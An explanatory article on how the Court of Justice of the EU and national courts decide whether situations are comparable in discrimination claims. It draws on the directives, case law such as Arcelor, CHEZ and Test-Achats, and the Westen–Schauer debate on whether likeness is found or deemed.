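# The comparator in EU discrimination law: how courts decide that two situations are comparable

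## What a comparator is and where EU law requires one

Under European Union law, someone who claims discrimination must normally point to another person or group, real or hypothetical, who was or would have been treated better in a comparable situation. Lawyers call this person or group the comparator. National courts apply the rules, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what they mean.

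*Discrimination* (2025), a set of slides that the Academy of European Law (ERA) used to train judges in Tallinn, gives a simple example. A customer from the ethnic majority enters a shop at 17.45, fifteen minutes before it closes. Five minutes later, the staff refuse to let in a customer from a visible minority. In a variant, the staff let the majority customer in at 17.55 and refuse the minority customer at 17.59. What has to be the same about the two customers before the refusal looks like discrimination?

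The two customers clearly don't have to be alike in every respect. They will differ in height, in name and in what they came to buy, and nobody thinks that matters. Their time of arrival does seem to matter, but not just as a count of minutes. The customers arrive five minutes apart in the first story and four minutes apart in the variant, yet the variant is harder for the claimant. A shop has a reason to refuse someone with one minute left to shop, and it's difficult to see the same reason applying to someone with ten.

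### The general principle and the definitions

The specific rules rest on a general principle of equal treatment. The Court has long said that this principle forbids authorities to treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, without an objective justification. A hospital treats different situations in the same way if it gives every nurse an identical workstation, including a nurse who uses a wheelchair. No one can apply either part of the principle without first deciding which situations are comparable.

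Under Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, everyone is equal before the law. The official explanations, reproduced in *Article 20* by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), trace this principle to the constitutions of the member states and to three judgments in which the Court had already recognised it: *Racke* (1984), *EARL* (1997) and *Karlsson* (2000). Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, so its list is open. Chopin and Germaine (2026) note that the Charter has had the same legal value as the EU Treaties since December 2009, in *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025*, their survey of the 27 member states for the European Commission. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law.

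Most claims are based on directives, EU laws that each member state has to write into its national law. The Council of the European Union adopted two of them in 2000. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, the Racial Equality Directive, covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, housing, and goods and services. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC*, the Employment Equality Directive, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work and in vocational training. Lawyers call these grounds protected characteristics.

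Article 2 of each directive defines direct and indirect discrimination in almost the same words. Direct discrimination occurs where, "on grounds of" a protected characteristic, one person is treated worse than somebody else in a "comparable situation" is, has been or would be treated. Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people with that characteristic "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". There is no indirect discrimination if a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary".

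The shop's customer can rely on Directive 2000/43 because it covers goods and services. If the staff had refused the same customer for being too old, neither directive would have applied. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection on the other four grounds, and ERA's *EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, a list of the legislation and case law, still includes that text under proposals.

Separate directives cover sex discrimination. *Directive 2006/54/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2006) is the main one for working life, and *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2004) applies to shops, insurers and other suppliers. Both define direct and indirect discrimination much as the 2000 directives do. ERA also lists Directive 79/7 on state social security, Directive 92/85 on pregnant workers, Directive 2010/41 on the self-employed, Directive 2019/1158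 on parents and carers, and Directive 2023/970 on pay transparency.

### Where the comparison enters

A direct discrimination claim compares the claimant with another person. The definition's wording ("is, has been or would be") allows that person to be a current colleague, a predecessor in the job, or a hypothetical comparator, who is imagined in the claimant's situation but without the protected characteristic. ERA stresses that the treatment need not be bad in itself, only worse than what others get, got or would get. For example, a shop need not let anyone in at 17.50, but it may not admit one customer and refuse another because of ethnic origin.

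In an indirect discrimination claim, the court compares how a rule that applies to everyone affects different groups. One of ERA's examples is an employer's ban on beards. If most men of a certain religion wear beards and only a minority of other men do, the ban puts men of that religion at a particular disadvantage, even though the employer never mentioned religion.

A similar case arose in Baia Mare, Romania, where the council awarded points to applicants for social housing. Applicants gained points for enrolling their children in school and proving at least 80% attendance, and lost points if a child had dropped out. Chopin and Germaine report that about three quarters of the town's social housing residents were Roma, and that studies showed many Roma children don't attend school or leave early. In January 2024 Romania's equality body found the educational criteria indirectly discriminatory.

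The definition of indirect discrimination does not contain the words "comparable situation". It refers only to "other persons", and someone still has to choose who those are. Not all national legislatures have kept to the EU wording. Slovenia's statute requires the individual complainant to be in an equal or similar situation to the comparator in indirect cases too, a condition that the directives attach only to direct claims.

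Some forms of discrimination require no comparator. Harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, with the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity and creating a hostile or degrading environment. An employer cannot defend such conduct by showing that it humiliates everyone equally. An instruction to discriminate is also discrimination in itself. Under Article 2(2)(c) of Directive 2006/54, discrimination includes any less favourable treatment of a woman related to pregnancy or maternity leave. Unlike the general definition, that clause does not mention a comparable situation, so courts do not have to look for a man whose situation is comparable to a pregnant woman's.

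### The two jobs of comparison in a direct claim

ERA describes comparability as the core of the assessment because it has a "double function". First, it determines whether there is a wrong at all. The directives do not prohibit worse treatment in a situation that is not comparable, so a claimant who fails on this point loses before the court considers motive or cause.

If the situations are comparable, the comparison is evidence of the reason for the treatment. Suppose two customers arrive sober, polite and with plenty of time to shop, and the visible difference between them is ethnic origin. The more ordinary explanations for worse treatment the comparison rules out, the stronger the inference that ethnic origin was the reason. According to ERA, worse treatment in a comparable situation either proves the link to the protected characteristic or creates a presumption of it.

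A comparator may show that someone was treated worse without showing that a protected ground was the reason. Suppose the customer who got in was the manager's cousin. Being a cousin gives nobody a better claim to enter a shop, so the situations are still comparable and the customer who was refused was still treated worse, but the family tie may well explain why. ERA gives a similar case from recruitment, in which a firm hires a younger and less qualified applicant over an older one. If the firm proves that the reason was the younger applicant's family ties with the manager, the older applicant was treated worse, but not on grounds of age, and the directive doesn't prohibit nepotism.

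Discrimination depends on the ground of the treatment, so the claimant need not have the protected characteristic. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (C-83/14, 2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach, about six metres up, in a mostly Roma district. The complainant ran a shop there and was not Roma. The Court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could also protect her because she suffered the disadvantage together with her neighbours.

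### Proof and justification

People who discriminate rarely say so, and they hold most of the evidence. The directives therefore split the burden of proof. Under Article 8 of Directive 2000/43, the claimant must first establish facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The respondent must then prove that there was no breach. Article 10 of Directive 2000/78, Article 19 of Directive 2006/54 and Article 9 of Directive 2004/113 contain the same rule. It does not normally apply in criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

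What a claimant must show at the first step varies by country. The Czech Constitutional Court, in a decision that Chopin and Germaine describe, requires claimants to prove the disadvantage or unusual treatment, but only to allege that a protected characteristic was the reason. In practice, a good comparator is often a claimant's best evidence, but finding one can be hard. Employees seldom know what their colleagues earn, for example. In *Danfoss* (C-109/88, 1989), the Court of Justice addressed this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the employer where a pay system totally lacks transparency.

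An Irish decision of 2023, also in Chopin and Germaine's survey, shows the steps in order. A police officer with disabilities had served for 16 years, partly from home. The force found her and about 200 colleagues eligible for promotion to sergeant, promoted nearly all the others, and told her that her promotion was held up on medical grounds. These colleagues were her comparators, since the force's list had put her in the same position as them. That was enough for a presumption of disability discrimination. The force then argued that it had grave concerns about her psychological health. A medical report had found her fit for non-confrontational duties with adjustments, and the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears such claims in Ireland, did not accept the force's account. It awarded her €50,000.

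A respondent may also try to justify the treatment, but the rules on justification differ for direct and indirect discrimination. The definition of indirect discrimination itself allows for justification. A restaurant that forbids its waiters to wear anything on the head may defend the rule by showing that it has a real aim unconnected with religion or ethnicity, that the rule can achieve that aim, and that there is no less harmful way to achieve it. Even then, according to ERA, the defence fails if the harm to the people affected outweighs the benefit.

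The definition of direct discrimination has no such clause. A neutral rule may have a legitimate purpose and still fall harder on some people than on others, so a court can weigh the purpose against the effect. If ethnic origin was itself the reason for the refusal, the legislature has already decided that the reason is a bad one. Separate articles contain exceptions, most of them narrow. A characteristic related to the protected ground may be a genuine and determining requirement of a particular job, and the recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles) reserve this exception for "very limited circumstances". Employers with a religious ethos have a separate rule. Under Directive 2004/113, a supplier may serve only or mainly one sex if a legitimate aim justifies it, as with a women's shelter. The exception for age is wide. Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 lets member states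 allow even direct age distinctions for reasons such as employment policy, if the means are appropriate and necessary.

Not every national system rules out a general justification for direct discrimination. Chopin and Germaine find that Hungary and Finland allow one in some cases, and that Estonian courts tend to accept objective reasons for it. Where the law does rule it out, the comparison matters more, because a respondent who cannot plead a good reason for treating two people differently can still argue that they were not in comparable situations.

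### How a question reaches the Court of Justice

The shop's customer must sue under the national law that implements the directive, in a national court rather than the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. If the national court is unsure what the directive means, it can ask the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Most of the case law on comparability comes from this preliminary reference procedure.

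The national judge suspends the case and sends the Court of Justice a written question, typically whether the directive precludes a rule like the one in dispute. Any court may refer a question when it needs the answer to give judgment. A court whose decisions are not open to appeal must refer it, unless the Court of Justice has already settled the point or the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. The parties can urge a judge to refer, but the judge decides. The parties, the Commission and the governments of the member states may then submit their views, and in many cases an Advocate General, an independent member of the Court, proposes an answer first. The Court interprets EU law and sends the case back to the referring court, which must follow that interpretation when it decides the claim.

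Only a court or tribunal can refer a question to the Court of Justice. In *Belov* (C-394/11, 2013), the Court declined to answer questions from Bulgaria's equality commission about high-mounted electricity meters because the commission was not acting as a court. The Court considered the same practice two years later in *CHEZ*, after a court in Sofia referred questions about it. The European Commission can also take a member state to the Court for failing to implement a directive properly, which doesn't depend on an individual's claim.

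Recital 15 of both 2000 directives leaves it to national bodies to assess the facts from which one may infer discrimination. The meaning of "comparable situation" is a question of EU law, but whether two particular people were in one also depends on the facts. The Court sometimes answers both questions itself, and at other times gives criteria and leaves the finding to the national judge.

### What the texts leave out

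Neither the directives nor the Charter defines a comparable situation. ERA tells judges that the situations need not be the same, only similar enough to show whether the claimant was treated worse than the comparator. That is a fair description, but it doesn't help a judge much because it leaves open how similar is similar enough. The slides then list cases without answers. Is a nurse who uses a wheelchair in a comparable situation to a nurse who doesn't? Is a job applicant who, for religious reasons, greets people with a hand on the chest in a comparable situation to an employee who shakes hands? Are two customers with different types of hair in a comparable situation if the hairdresser has only learned to cut one type?

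The legislature has given a few hints about comparability. Recital 12 of Directive 2004/113 contains a rare example of situations that are not comparable, namely differences in healthcare that result from the physical differences between men and women. The example is hard to generalise from, because hair is a physical difference too, and few people would want that alone to settle the hairdresser's case.

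EU law gives the fullest guidance on comparators for equal pay. The *Directive to strengthen the application of the principle of equal pay* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2023) lists four factors in its recitals for deciding whether two jobs are of equal value: skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. The comparator may have held the job at a different time, and may work for a different employer if a single source, such as a collective agreement, sets both workers' pay. Employers are to weigh the four factors according to their relevance to the job, so two employers could still reach different answers about whether a nurse and a technician do work of equal value.

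Outside pay there is no list, so the Court has had to supply its own test. It has mostly done so by looking at the purpose of the contested measure, meaning the rule or practice that the claimant challenges.

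## Similarity that is found and similarity that is deemed

The purpose of a measure can decide whether two situations are comparable only if the situations themselves do not already determine the answer. If they do not, nothing about two workers makes them comparable until somebody decides which facts count, and a claimant may wonder whether judges find the answer or invent it.

Much of the modern argument about this goes back to *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), an article by the American law professor Peter Westen. He argued that the old maxim "treat like cases alike", which also underlies the EU's general principle of equal treatment, has no content of its own.

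### Westen's argument

Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, a reply from the same year, sets out the reasoning, which runs in four steps:

1. No two people are alike in every respect, and any two people are alike in some respect. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody. If it meant alike in some respect, everybody would have to get the same treatment.
2. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally. Nature does not supply a list of those, so somebody has to adopt a standard of relevance.
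3. Such a standard already prescribes a treatment for the people who meet it.
4. Anyone who applies the standard correctly to each person in turn has done everything the maxim requires. Equality adds nothing.

Peters, in *Foolish Consistency* (1996), illustrates the argument with a statute that admits people to legal practice if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. Two candidates, X and Y, may share a height, a birth year and a taste in clothes, but these don't affect whether they may practise. Their exam results matter only because the statute makes passing the condition of admission. To call X and Y alike for this purpose is to say that both may practise law or that neither may. The maxim then amounts to "people with the same entitlement have the same entitlement", which is true but useless.

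Westen also thought the maxim did harm. People who argue about equality may suppose that the idea itself gives them rights, and so neglect the standard, which is what they actually disagree about. He wanted lawyers and moral philosophers to stop using equality to explain anything. In the shop example from the judges' training slides, he would have wanted people to ask what entitles a person to come in at 17.50 instead of whether the two customers were alike.

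### Why counting shared features doesn't help

Counting what people have in common cannot show that some pairs are more alike than others unless one first adopts a standard of comparison. This follows from a result that Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans, as long as one can tell the two swans apart.

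Given n distinct kinds of object, a predicate in Watanabe's sense is anything that is true of some kinds and false of the others, including the two trivial predicates that are true of all kinds or of none. Each predicate is defined by a yes or no for each kind, so there are 2^n predicates. A predicate shared by two particular kinds must have a yes for both, which leaves n − 2 free choices. Every pair of kinds therefore shares the same number of predicates, 2^(n−2).

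The shop is an example with n = 4. Customers came either early or late and belong to either the ethnic majority or the minority, which makes four kinds of customer and 16 predicates. Any two kinds share exactly four predicates. The table lists the shared predicates for two of the pairs.

| Early majority customer and early minority customer | Early majority customer and late minority customer |
|---|---|
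| Came early | Came early and belongs to the majority, or came late and belongs to the minority |
| Came early or belongs to the majority | Came late or belongs to the majority |
| Came early or belongs to the minority | Came early or belongs to the minority |
| Is a customer of one of the four kinds | Is a customer of one of the four kinds |

The customers in the left column share an arrival time, while those in the right column seem to share nothing except being customers. The count is still four in both columns.

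Logic alone gives no reason to treat "belongs to the majority" as more basic than the top entry on the right, even though that entry may look like a string of words rather than a proper feature. Suppose we call a customer "matched" if the entry is true of them. Someone who started with "early" and "matched" as basic features could then define "belongs to the majority" as "early and matched, or late and unmatched".

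The theorem holds only if every predicate has equal weight. If "came early" gets a heavy weight and everything else gets none, the customers on the left are alike and those on the right are not. Watanabe concluded that people who find some things more alike than others are giving some predicates more importance, and that this importance comes from outside logic. It needn't come from a value judgement, though. A biologist who groups swans together can point to common descent, and a believer in real likenesses can accept the whole proof and reply that the weights come from nature. The theorem also doesn't prove that no two people are wholly alike, since it assumes distinct kinds from the start. It adds to Westen's opening step by showing that a tally of common features can't replace a standard of relevance.

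In the shop, legislation sets one of the weights. Directive 2000/43 in effect gives a weight of zero to ethnic origin and to every predicate that depends on it, which leaves two kinds of customer, early and late, instead of four. The Council chose that weight in 2000, and nobody could have found it by examining the customers.

### The replies to Westen

*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky, 1983) concedes that equality is not sufficient by itself, but argues that it is necessary because no other concept makes a difference in treatment matter in the first place. It therefore disputes the last step, the claim that equality adds nothing.

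Chemerinsky also denied that the maxim is circular. In the passage that Peters quotes, he argues that asking who should get the same treatment leads to a set of social values, not back to "like people". Peters replies that Westen said the same thing. Once values from outside the maxim have settled who is alike, the maxim only repeats the result. Peters is right on this point, and the maxim is circular.

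Chemerinsky's examples are more persuasive than his logic. One comes from a real American case, in which San Francisco's supervisors granted laundry permits to 79 of 80 white applicants and refused every Chinese applicant. Peters thinks we can explain what was wrong with that without mentioning equality, because each Chinese applicant was refused a permit over a characteristic with no bearing on the right to run a laundry, and that is unjust however the other applicants fared.

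Westen's account of the wrong seems correct, but it leaves out how anyone would discover it. The ordinance was neutral on its face, and one Chinese applicant who had been refused a permit would have had little evidence to show a court. The 79 permits reveal the reason for the refusal. Comparison is therefore useful as evidence, even if Westen is right that it has no use in defining the injustice.

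Peters names Kent Greenawalt and Chemerinsky as the most notable of Westen's critics. Greenawalt disputed the definition of equality. He distinguished the formal principle that likes should be treated alike from substantive principles of equality, such as the principle that racial differences should not count. Substantive principles have content, but Westen would not call them principles of equality, because for him they are standards of relevance and belong to his second step. This part of the disagreement is therefore mostly about terminology. Greenawalt would call the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination a principle of equality with content, while Westen would call it a rule about which reasons are bad ones, but a court would apply it in the same way.

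In *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, Westen (1983) answered two critics, Chemerinsky and Anthony D'Amato. Using "all men are created equal" as his example, he argued that equality is empty by its meaning, and that people become confused when they neglect that meaning. This is a sufficient answer to examples in which a good standard, stated separately, already condemns the treatment.

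The argument is less convincing where a person's entitlement depends on what somebody else received. The bar exam statute determines X's treatment without reference to Y. In *Cresco* (C-193/17, 2019), by contrast, Austrian law gave a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of four churches, and other employees had a right to the day only by comparison with those members. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) cites the judgment as an example of levelling up, which means ending discrimination by giving the disadvantaged group what the favoured group has. The employer could not restore equality by withdrawing the holiday and had to extend it to the other workers.

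Westen also answered this kind of case, by distinguishing comparative from non-comparative standards, as Waldron (1991) reports in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book on the subject. The right to demonstrate is non-comparative, since each citizen has it by being a citizen. Voting is comparative, since the worth of a vote depends on the weight of everyone else's. Westen argued that even a comparative standard can be stated without the word "equality", and he was right, since "give every worker what the favoured workers get" does so. But applying that standard still requires a comparison, which a claimant under the directives has to establish, so his argument is much more an objection to the word than to the comparator.

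Burton objected to the third step, in which Westen assumed that once there is a standard, its terms settle how to treat people. Burton imagined two American state laws, one against hanging the Governor in effigy and one against hanging any person, the Governor included. The US Constitution protects "freedom of speech", but hanging an effigy isn't obviously speech, and hanging a Governor might forcefully express a political view. Yet clearly only the effigy law is constitutionally doubtful, because hanging an effigy is more like giving a lecture against the Governor, and hanging the Governor is more like killing one's spouse. Nobody can deduce that answer from the words "freedom of speech". Applying the rule requires a judgement of likeness, and judging likeness requires a rule, a regress that Burton compared to standing between a barber's mirrors. He concluded that lawyers should keep both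 rules and equality, since Westen's method would abolish both.

Article 2 of the directives is a clear example of Burton's problem, because the terms of its rule on direct discrimination require the judge to look for a comparable situation.

Waldron pressed on a different point, namely how anyone chooses the standard. He agreed that much talk of equality is redundant. But he took the case of the Israeli government, which during Iraqi missile attacks issued gas masks to its citizens and not to the other inhabitants of the occupied territories, on the ground that there weren't enough. Westen's advice would be to pick the right principle for distributing scarce masks and forget about equality. Waldron considered three candidates:

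- Under a rule of citizens first, non-citizens get no masks and nothing in return.
- Under a rule of rescue workers first, people who go without a mask at least have a better chance of help.
- Under a rule of the most vulnerable first, masks go to people without a sealed room. If they face a 50% chance of harm in an attack and everyone else faces 10%, the masks bring them close to 10%.

A government that owes equal concern to everyone it rules has a reason to reject the first candidate. Waldron admits that equal concern gives no reason to choose between the other two. But this is still the strongest reply to Westen, because it shows that equality can rule out a standard of relevance before anyone has applied it, which Westen said it never does.

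None of these critics shows that two people can be alike in a legally relevant way without a standard from outside the comparison. That part of Westen's argument survives, and it is the part that discrimination law needs. The outside standard is the normative baseline, which is chosen on grounds of value and determines both which likenesses count and what treatment is due. Weerts and colleagues, following Westen, observe that choosing a comparator also fixes the baseline. For example, someone who compares the nurse who uses a wheelchair with a colleague of the same grade and duties has already decided that grade and duties count. The baseline must also determine whether she is due an identical workstation or one that she can use equally well.

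### Schauer on precedent

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer reached a similar view of likeness in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* (2018) by studying precedent, the practice by which judges follow earlier decisions even when they think them mistaken. Schauer argued that precedent involves treating unlike cases alike, contrary to the usual defence that like cases deserve like results.

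Occasionally, a court faces the same question that an earlier court answered. Schauer compares this to two people who each own a dark blue 2008 Subaru Outback and would say that they have the same car, not similar ones. Far more often, the new case is like the old one in some ways and unlike it in others, and the court has to decide whether to treat the two as the same. If it does treat them as the same, it counts the similarities as relevant and the differences as irrelevant. Schauer calls this ascribing likeness, as opposed to discovering it. What matters is what the decision-maker "deems to be similar", not what is similar "in some deep ontological sense".

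His phrases name two ideas. Ontological similarity is likeness that would exist in the things themselves, whatever anyone decided. Deemed similarity is likeness that a decision-maker ascribes by treating some shared features as relevant and some differences as irrelevant. English judges once deemed the island of Minorca to be in London so that a London court could hear a case, although everyone knew it was not there.

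Pass/fail grading is a more everyday example. Some students do brilliantly and others barely pass, but they all get the same grade. The differences between their performances are real and, on most views of education, relevant. The school deliberately treats these unlike performances alike, perhaps to discourage competition or to let students try hard subjects.

Schauer limits the claim, expecting disagreement only from people who believe in natural similarities between different acts, events, artefacts and "non-natural kinds". The biologist can therefore still find natural similarities between the swans. The situations that discrimination law compares, such as two jobs or two claims to a pension, are mostly products of human arrangements, so Schauer's claim applies to them. Disputes over pregnancy or disability are harder cases because they depend partly on physical facts, but those facts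 do not settle whether a given difference should matter to a wage or a promotion.

In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011), the Court of Justice deemed men and women comparable in this way. Directive 2004/113 set a general rule of equal insurance premiums for both sexes, but let member states allow insurers to keep using sex as a risk factor. The Council doubted that men and women were in comparable situations, since the statistics on their risks may differ. Without disputing the statistics, the Court reasoned that the directive itself rested on the premise that men and women are comparable with respect to premiums. It therefore disregarded the difference in risk, even though that difference had predictive value for insurers, and struck down the open-ended exception.

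### From precedent to discrimination

Weerts and colleagues apply Schauer's idea to the Court of Justice. Their paper compares EU law with fairness metrics, the numerical tests that computer scientists use to check automated decisions for bias, to see whether a designer could use the case law to choose a metric. They argue that similarity in the Court's discrimination test, as in precedent, depends on what the Court deems similar. The Court has not been explicit about the normative framework behind those decisions, which they say leads to inconsistencies. They conclude that shifts in its choice of baseline are "difficult to predict in the absence of an explicit reference framework", and add that changing social norms add to the difficulty.

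In his account of precedent, Schauer argues that relevance is something people ascribe, and that judges sometimes have good reason to ignore differences that they themselves consider relevant. His reasons are institutional. People rely on past decisions, and a court whose members disagree with one another and with their predecessors needs some way to keep its case law coherent. He cites Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who dissented when the Court protected contraception but later accepted that decision as a basis for protecting abortion. Stewart could see the differences between the two but set them aside for the sake of precedent.

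The part about ascribing relevance carries over to discrimination claims fairly easily, but the part about ignoring relevant differences does not. When a worker complains that a colleague got a better pension, stability gives the Court no reason to overlook a difference between them that matters to pensions. The second half of the EU's general principle, which restricts treating different situations in the same way, is a reason to take that difference into account. In *Test-Achats*, the Court disregarded the difference in risk because of the directive's own commitment to equal treatment of the sexes, not to protect a line of earlier decisions.

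In a discrimination judgment, the Court often compares the claimant with another person and the case with its own earlier cases, and these two comparisons are easily confused. Suppose the Court has held that two groups of workers are comparable for one kind of allowance, and it then receives a claim about a slightly different allowance. Schauer's reasons bear on whether the Court should follow its earlier ruling, but not on whether the two groups were comparable in the first place. Weerts and colleagues mention precedent and the discrimination test in a single sentence, as though the same point applied to both in the same way.

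Weerts and colleagues' claim about prediction needs separate support, because a deemed similarity can be perfectly predictable. A student who knows that the pass mark is 50 can predict from any script's mark whether it will pass, even though the examiners could have chosen 40. A baseline is hard to predict when nobody has stated it, or when the people who apply it keep changing it. They trace the difficulty to the missing framework, a fault the Court could at least partly repair by giving fuller reasons.

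Some of the clearest examples cited as inconsistency concern the line between direct and indirect discrimination rather than comparability. In *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990), the Court treated a refusal to hire because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, since only women can become pregnant. In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), a lender demanded extra proof of identity from a customer born outside the EU, and the Court did not accept that country of birth was inseparable from ethnic origin. It is fair to ask where the line between those judgments runs, but they don't show the Court changing its mind about who is comparable with whom. The cases on same-sex couples are better evidence of that, because the baseline did move in them.

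Weerts and colleagues also supply evidence against the thesis. They note that the Court has consistently required situations to be similar only in light of the nature and purpose of the contested measure, not in absolute terms, which provides a framework, though a thin one. They also describe the rule on levelling up as clear. Under that rule, the disadvantaged group gets what the favoured group has until the authorities restore equal treatment, provided there is a valid point of reference. Once the Court has found discrimination of this kind, a lawyer can therefore say with some confidence what treatment is due. It is much harder to predict which similarities will count, and the thesis is persuasive only on that question. That question also matters most to anyone designing an automated system, who has to decide which people are alike before any dispute arises.

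### What limits the choice

In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017), Schauer and the psychologist Barbara Spellman take a position between the view that likeness is discovered and the view that it is simply decreed. They argue that legal training and experience change what lawyers perceive as similar. An experienced lawyer may see that two cases belong together before being able to state the rule that connects them, and other experienced lawyers will tend to see it too. Burton's hanging cases fit this view well, because the answer is easy even though no text dictates it.

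Lawyers' shared training makes deemed similarity more reliable than one would expect from logic alone. It doesn't make the similarity ontological, since lawyers may agree only because they have read the same cases. Shared training can also pass on a blind spot. A profession that had always thought of marriage as a category of its own would reliably have seen an unmarried couple as being in a different situation. Expertise is likely to help least with new kinds of claim, where there are few earlier cases to learn from, and those are the questions that national judges have most reason to refer to the Court of Justice. Its judges come from 27 national legal systems, so they have less training in common than the members of a single national court.

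A similarity that is deemed need not be arbitrary. Waldron gives the example of two objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces, which are unequal on a laboratory balance but both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale. The purpose of the weighing, rather than any fact about the objects, determines which instrument to use, and a chemist who used the grocer's scale for a delicate experiment would be making a mistake. Once someone has chosen the scale, the reading is a matter of fact.

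The Court's choice of baseline is open to criticism in the same way. Legislation already rules out some choices, since a judge may not find two customers incomparable because their ethnic origins differ. The Court's earlier judgments narrow the choice further, and the Court must publish reasons that later litigants can cite against it. If a national judge found the two customers incomparable because one was taller, the judge would be deeming height relevant, and the claimant could challenge its relevance to letting people into a shop.

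## Judging comparability by the purpose of the contested measure

The Court of Justice identifies the purpose of the contested measure and uses it to decide which facts are relevant to the comparison. If a shop turns late customers away so that its staff can finish on time, a customer's arrival time is relevant but their height is not. The Court reasons in much the same way about pensions, public holidays and emissions permits.

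### The formula and its four steps

The Court stated its comparability test in full in *WA v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) (C-450/18), a case about a Spanish pension supplement, using wording from *MB* (C-451/16, 2018), a case on gender recognition. Two situations must be similar but need not be identical. A judge must assess them in a "specific and concrete manner", paying particular attention to the subject matter and purpose of the legislation. Where relevant, the judge also considers the aims of the wider field, such as social security.

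The reasoning usually runs in four steps:

1. Identify the measure that draws the distinction, such as the one article that grants a supplement.
2. Fix the purpose of that measure.
3. Work out which features of people or firms matter to that purpose.
4. Compare the claimant with the comparator on those features alone.

The Court tells judges to consider "all the elements which characterise" the situations, and "in particular" the purpose of the contested measure, so a judge could in theory rely on a feature that has no bearing on that purpose. In practice the Court tends to set such features aside, even when the parties care about them a great deal.

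### Steel, plastics and aluminium

The formula originated outside the case law on sex and religious discrimination. When the Court set it out in *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2008) (C-127/07), it cited judgments from the 1970s about farm products. *Arcelor* also involved no protected characteristic, and the steelmakers relied on the general principle of equal treatment.

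In 2003 the EU created a market in allowances to emit greenhouse gases. Steelworks had to join, but producers of plastics and aluminium did not. Arcelor and other steel firms asked the French authorities to repeal the decree that applied the scheme to them, got no answer, and sued. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, thought the three industries were in a comparable situation because they emit the same gases and their products partly compete. It asked the Court of Justice whether the directive behind the decree was valid.

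The contested measure was the directive's list of activities covered by the scheme. To determine its purpose, the Court read the directive's opening articles and recitals together with the Commission's policy papers. It found that the scheme was meant to protect the environment by helping the EU meet its commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, while keeping the cost of cutting emissions as low as possible.

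The way the scheme keeps costs low also affects which industries are comparable. Each plant must hand in allowances equal to its emissions for the year, and may buy or sell them. Suppose a steelworks can cut a tonne of CO2 for €10 and a chemical plant can do so for €50. If the steelworks cuts one extra tonne and sells its spare allowance to the chemical plant for €30, each is €20 better off and total emissions are the same as if each had made its own cut. The market depends on participants having different costs, so a cost difference between two industries is a reason to put them in the same scheme, even though it might seem to set them apart.

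The Court derived two features from this purpose. All greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to dangerous climate change, and every sector that emits them can take part in trading. Steel, chemicals (including plastics) and non-ferrous metals (including aluminium) share both features, so the Court held that they were in a comparable position.

The Court did not treat competition between the sectors as decisive, although the Conseil d'État had mentioned it. It also rejected the quantity of CO2 that each sector emits as a test, although the EU institutions had relied on it. In *Ruckdeschel* (1977), one of the farm cases it cited, the Court had asked whether starch could replace a rival product, a flour called quellmehl, because the makers of one received a subsidy that the makers of the other had lost. That question was very relevant to a subsidy, but it has little bearing on climate protection.

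The steelmakers still lost, because the Court found the difference in treatment justified. The scheme was new and complicated, and too many participants could have disrupted it, so the Court allowed the legislature to start with some sectors and add others later. The Court considered the figures when it assessed this justification.

| Sector | CO2 emissions in 1990 | In the scheme at first? | Court's main reason for accepting the exclusion |
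|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 174.8 million tonnes | Yes | |
| Chemicals | 26.2 million tonnes | No | About 34,000 installations, against about 10,000 in the whole scheme |
| Non-ferrous metals | 16.2 million tonnes | No | Direct emissions less than a tenth of steel's |

The steelmakers disputed both reasons. They said that 96 chemical sites produced nearly 59% of that sector's CO2, so the scheme could have covered only those sites. The Court answered that these statistics did not prove the point because they counted "facilities", each of which may contain several installations. The steelmakers also noted that the scheme included pulp and paper, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, less than non-ferrous metals. The Court did not answer this directly and made only the general point that the legislature could proceed sector by sector.

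The Court thus did not treat tonnage as essential to whether the sectors were comparable, but then took it into account in deciding whether the legislature could treat them differently. This follows from the purpose the Court chose for the directive. If it had described that purpose as launching a workable market with a manageable number of large emitters, tonnage and the number of installations would have been relevant features, and the sectors might not have been comparable. The steelmakers would still have lost, but the legislature would not have had to prove that it had objective reasons for leaving the other sectors out.

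### Payments to mothers and claims by fathers

In *Abdoulaye* (C-218/98, 1999), the carmaker Renault paid women 7,500 French francs when they went on maternity leave. Male employees wanted the same, arguing that a birth concerns the father as well as the mother. Renault replied that women on leave could miss promotions, training and performance-related raises. The Court held that equal pay law allows a payment to women alone if it is designed to offset the disadvantages at work caused by taking maternity leave. Fathers did not take maternity leave, so their situation was not comparable.

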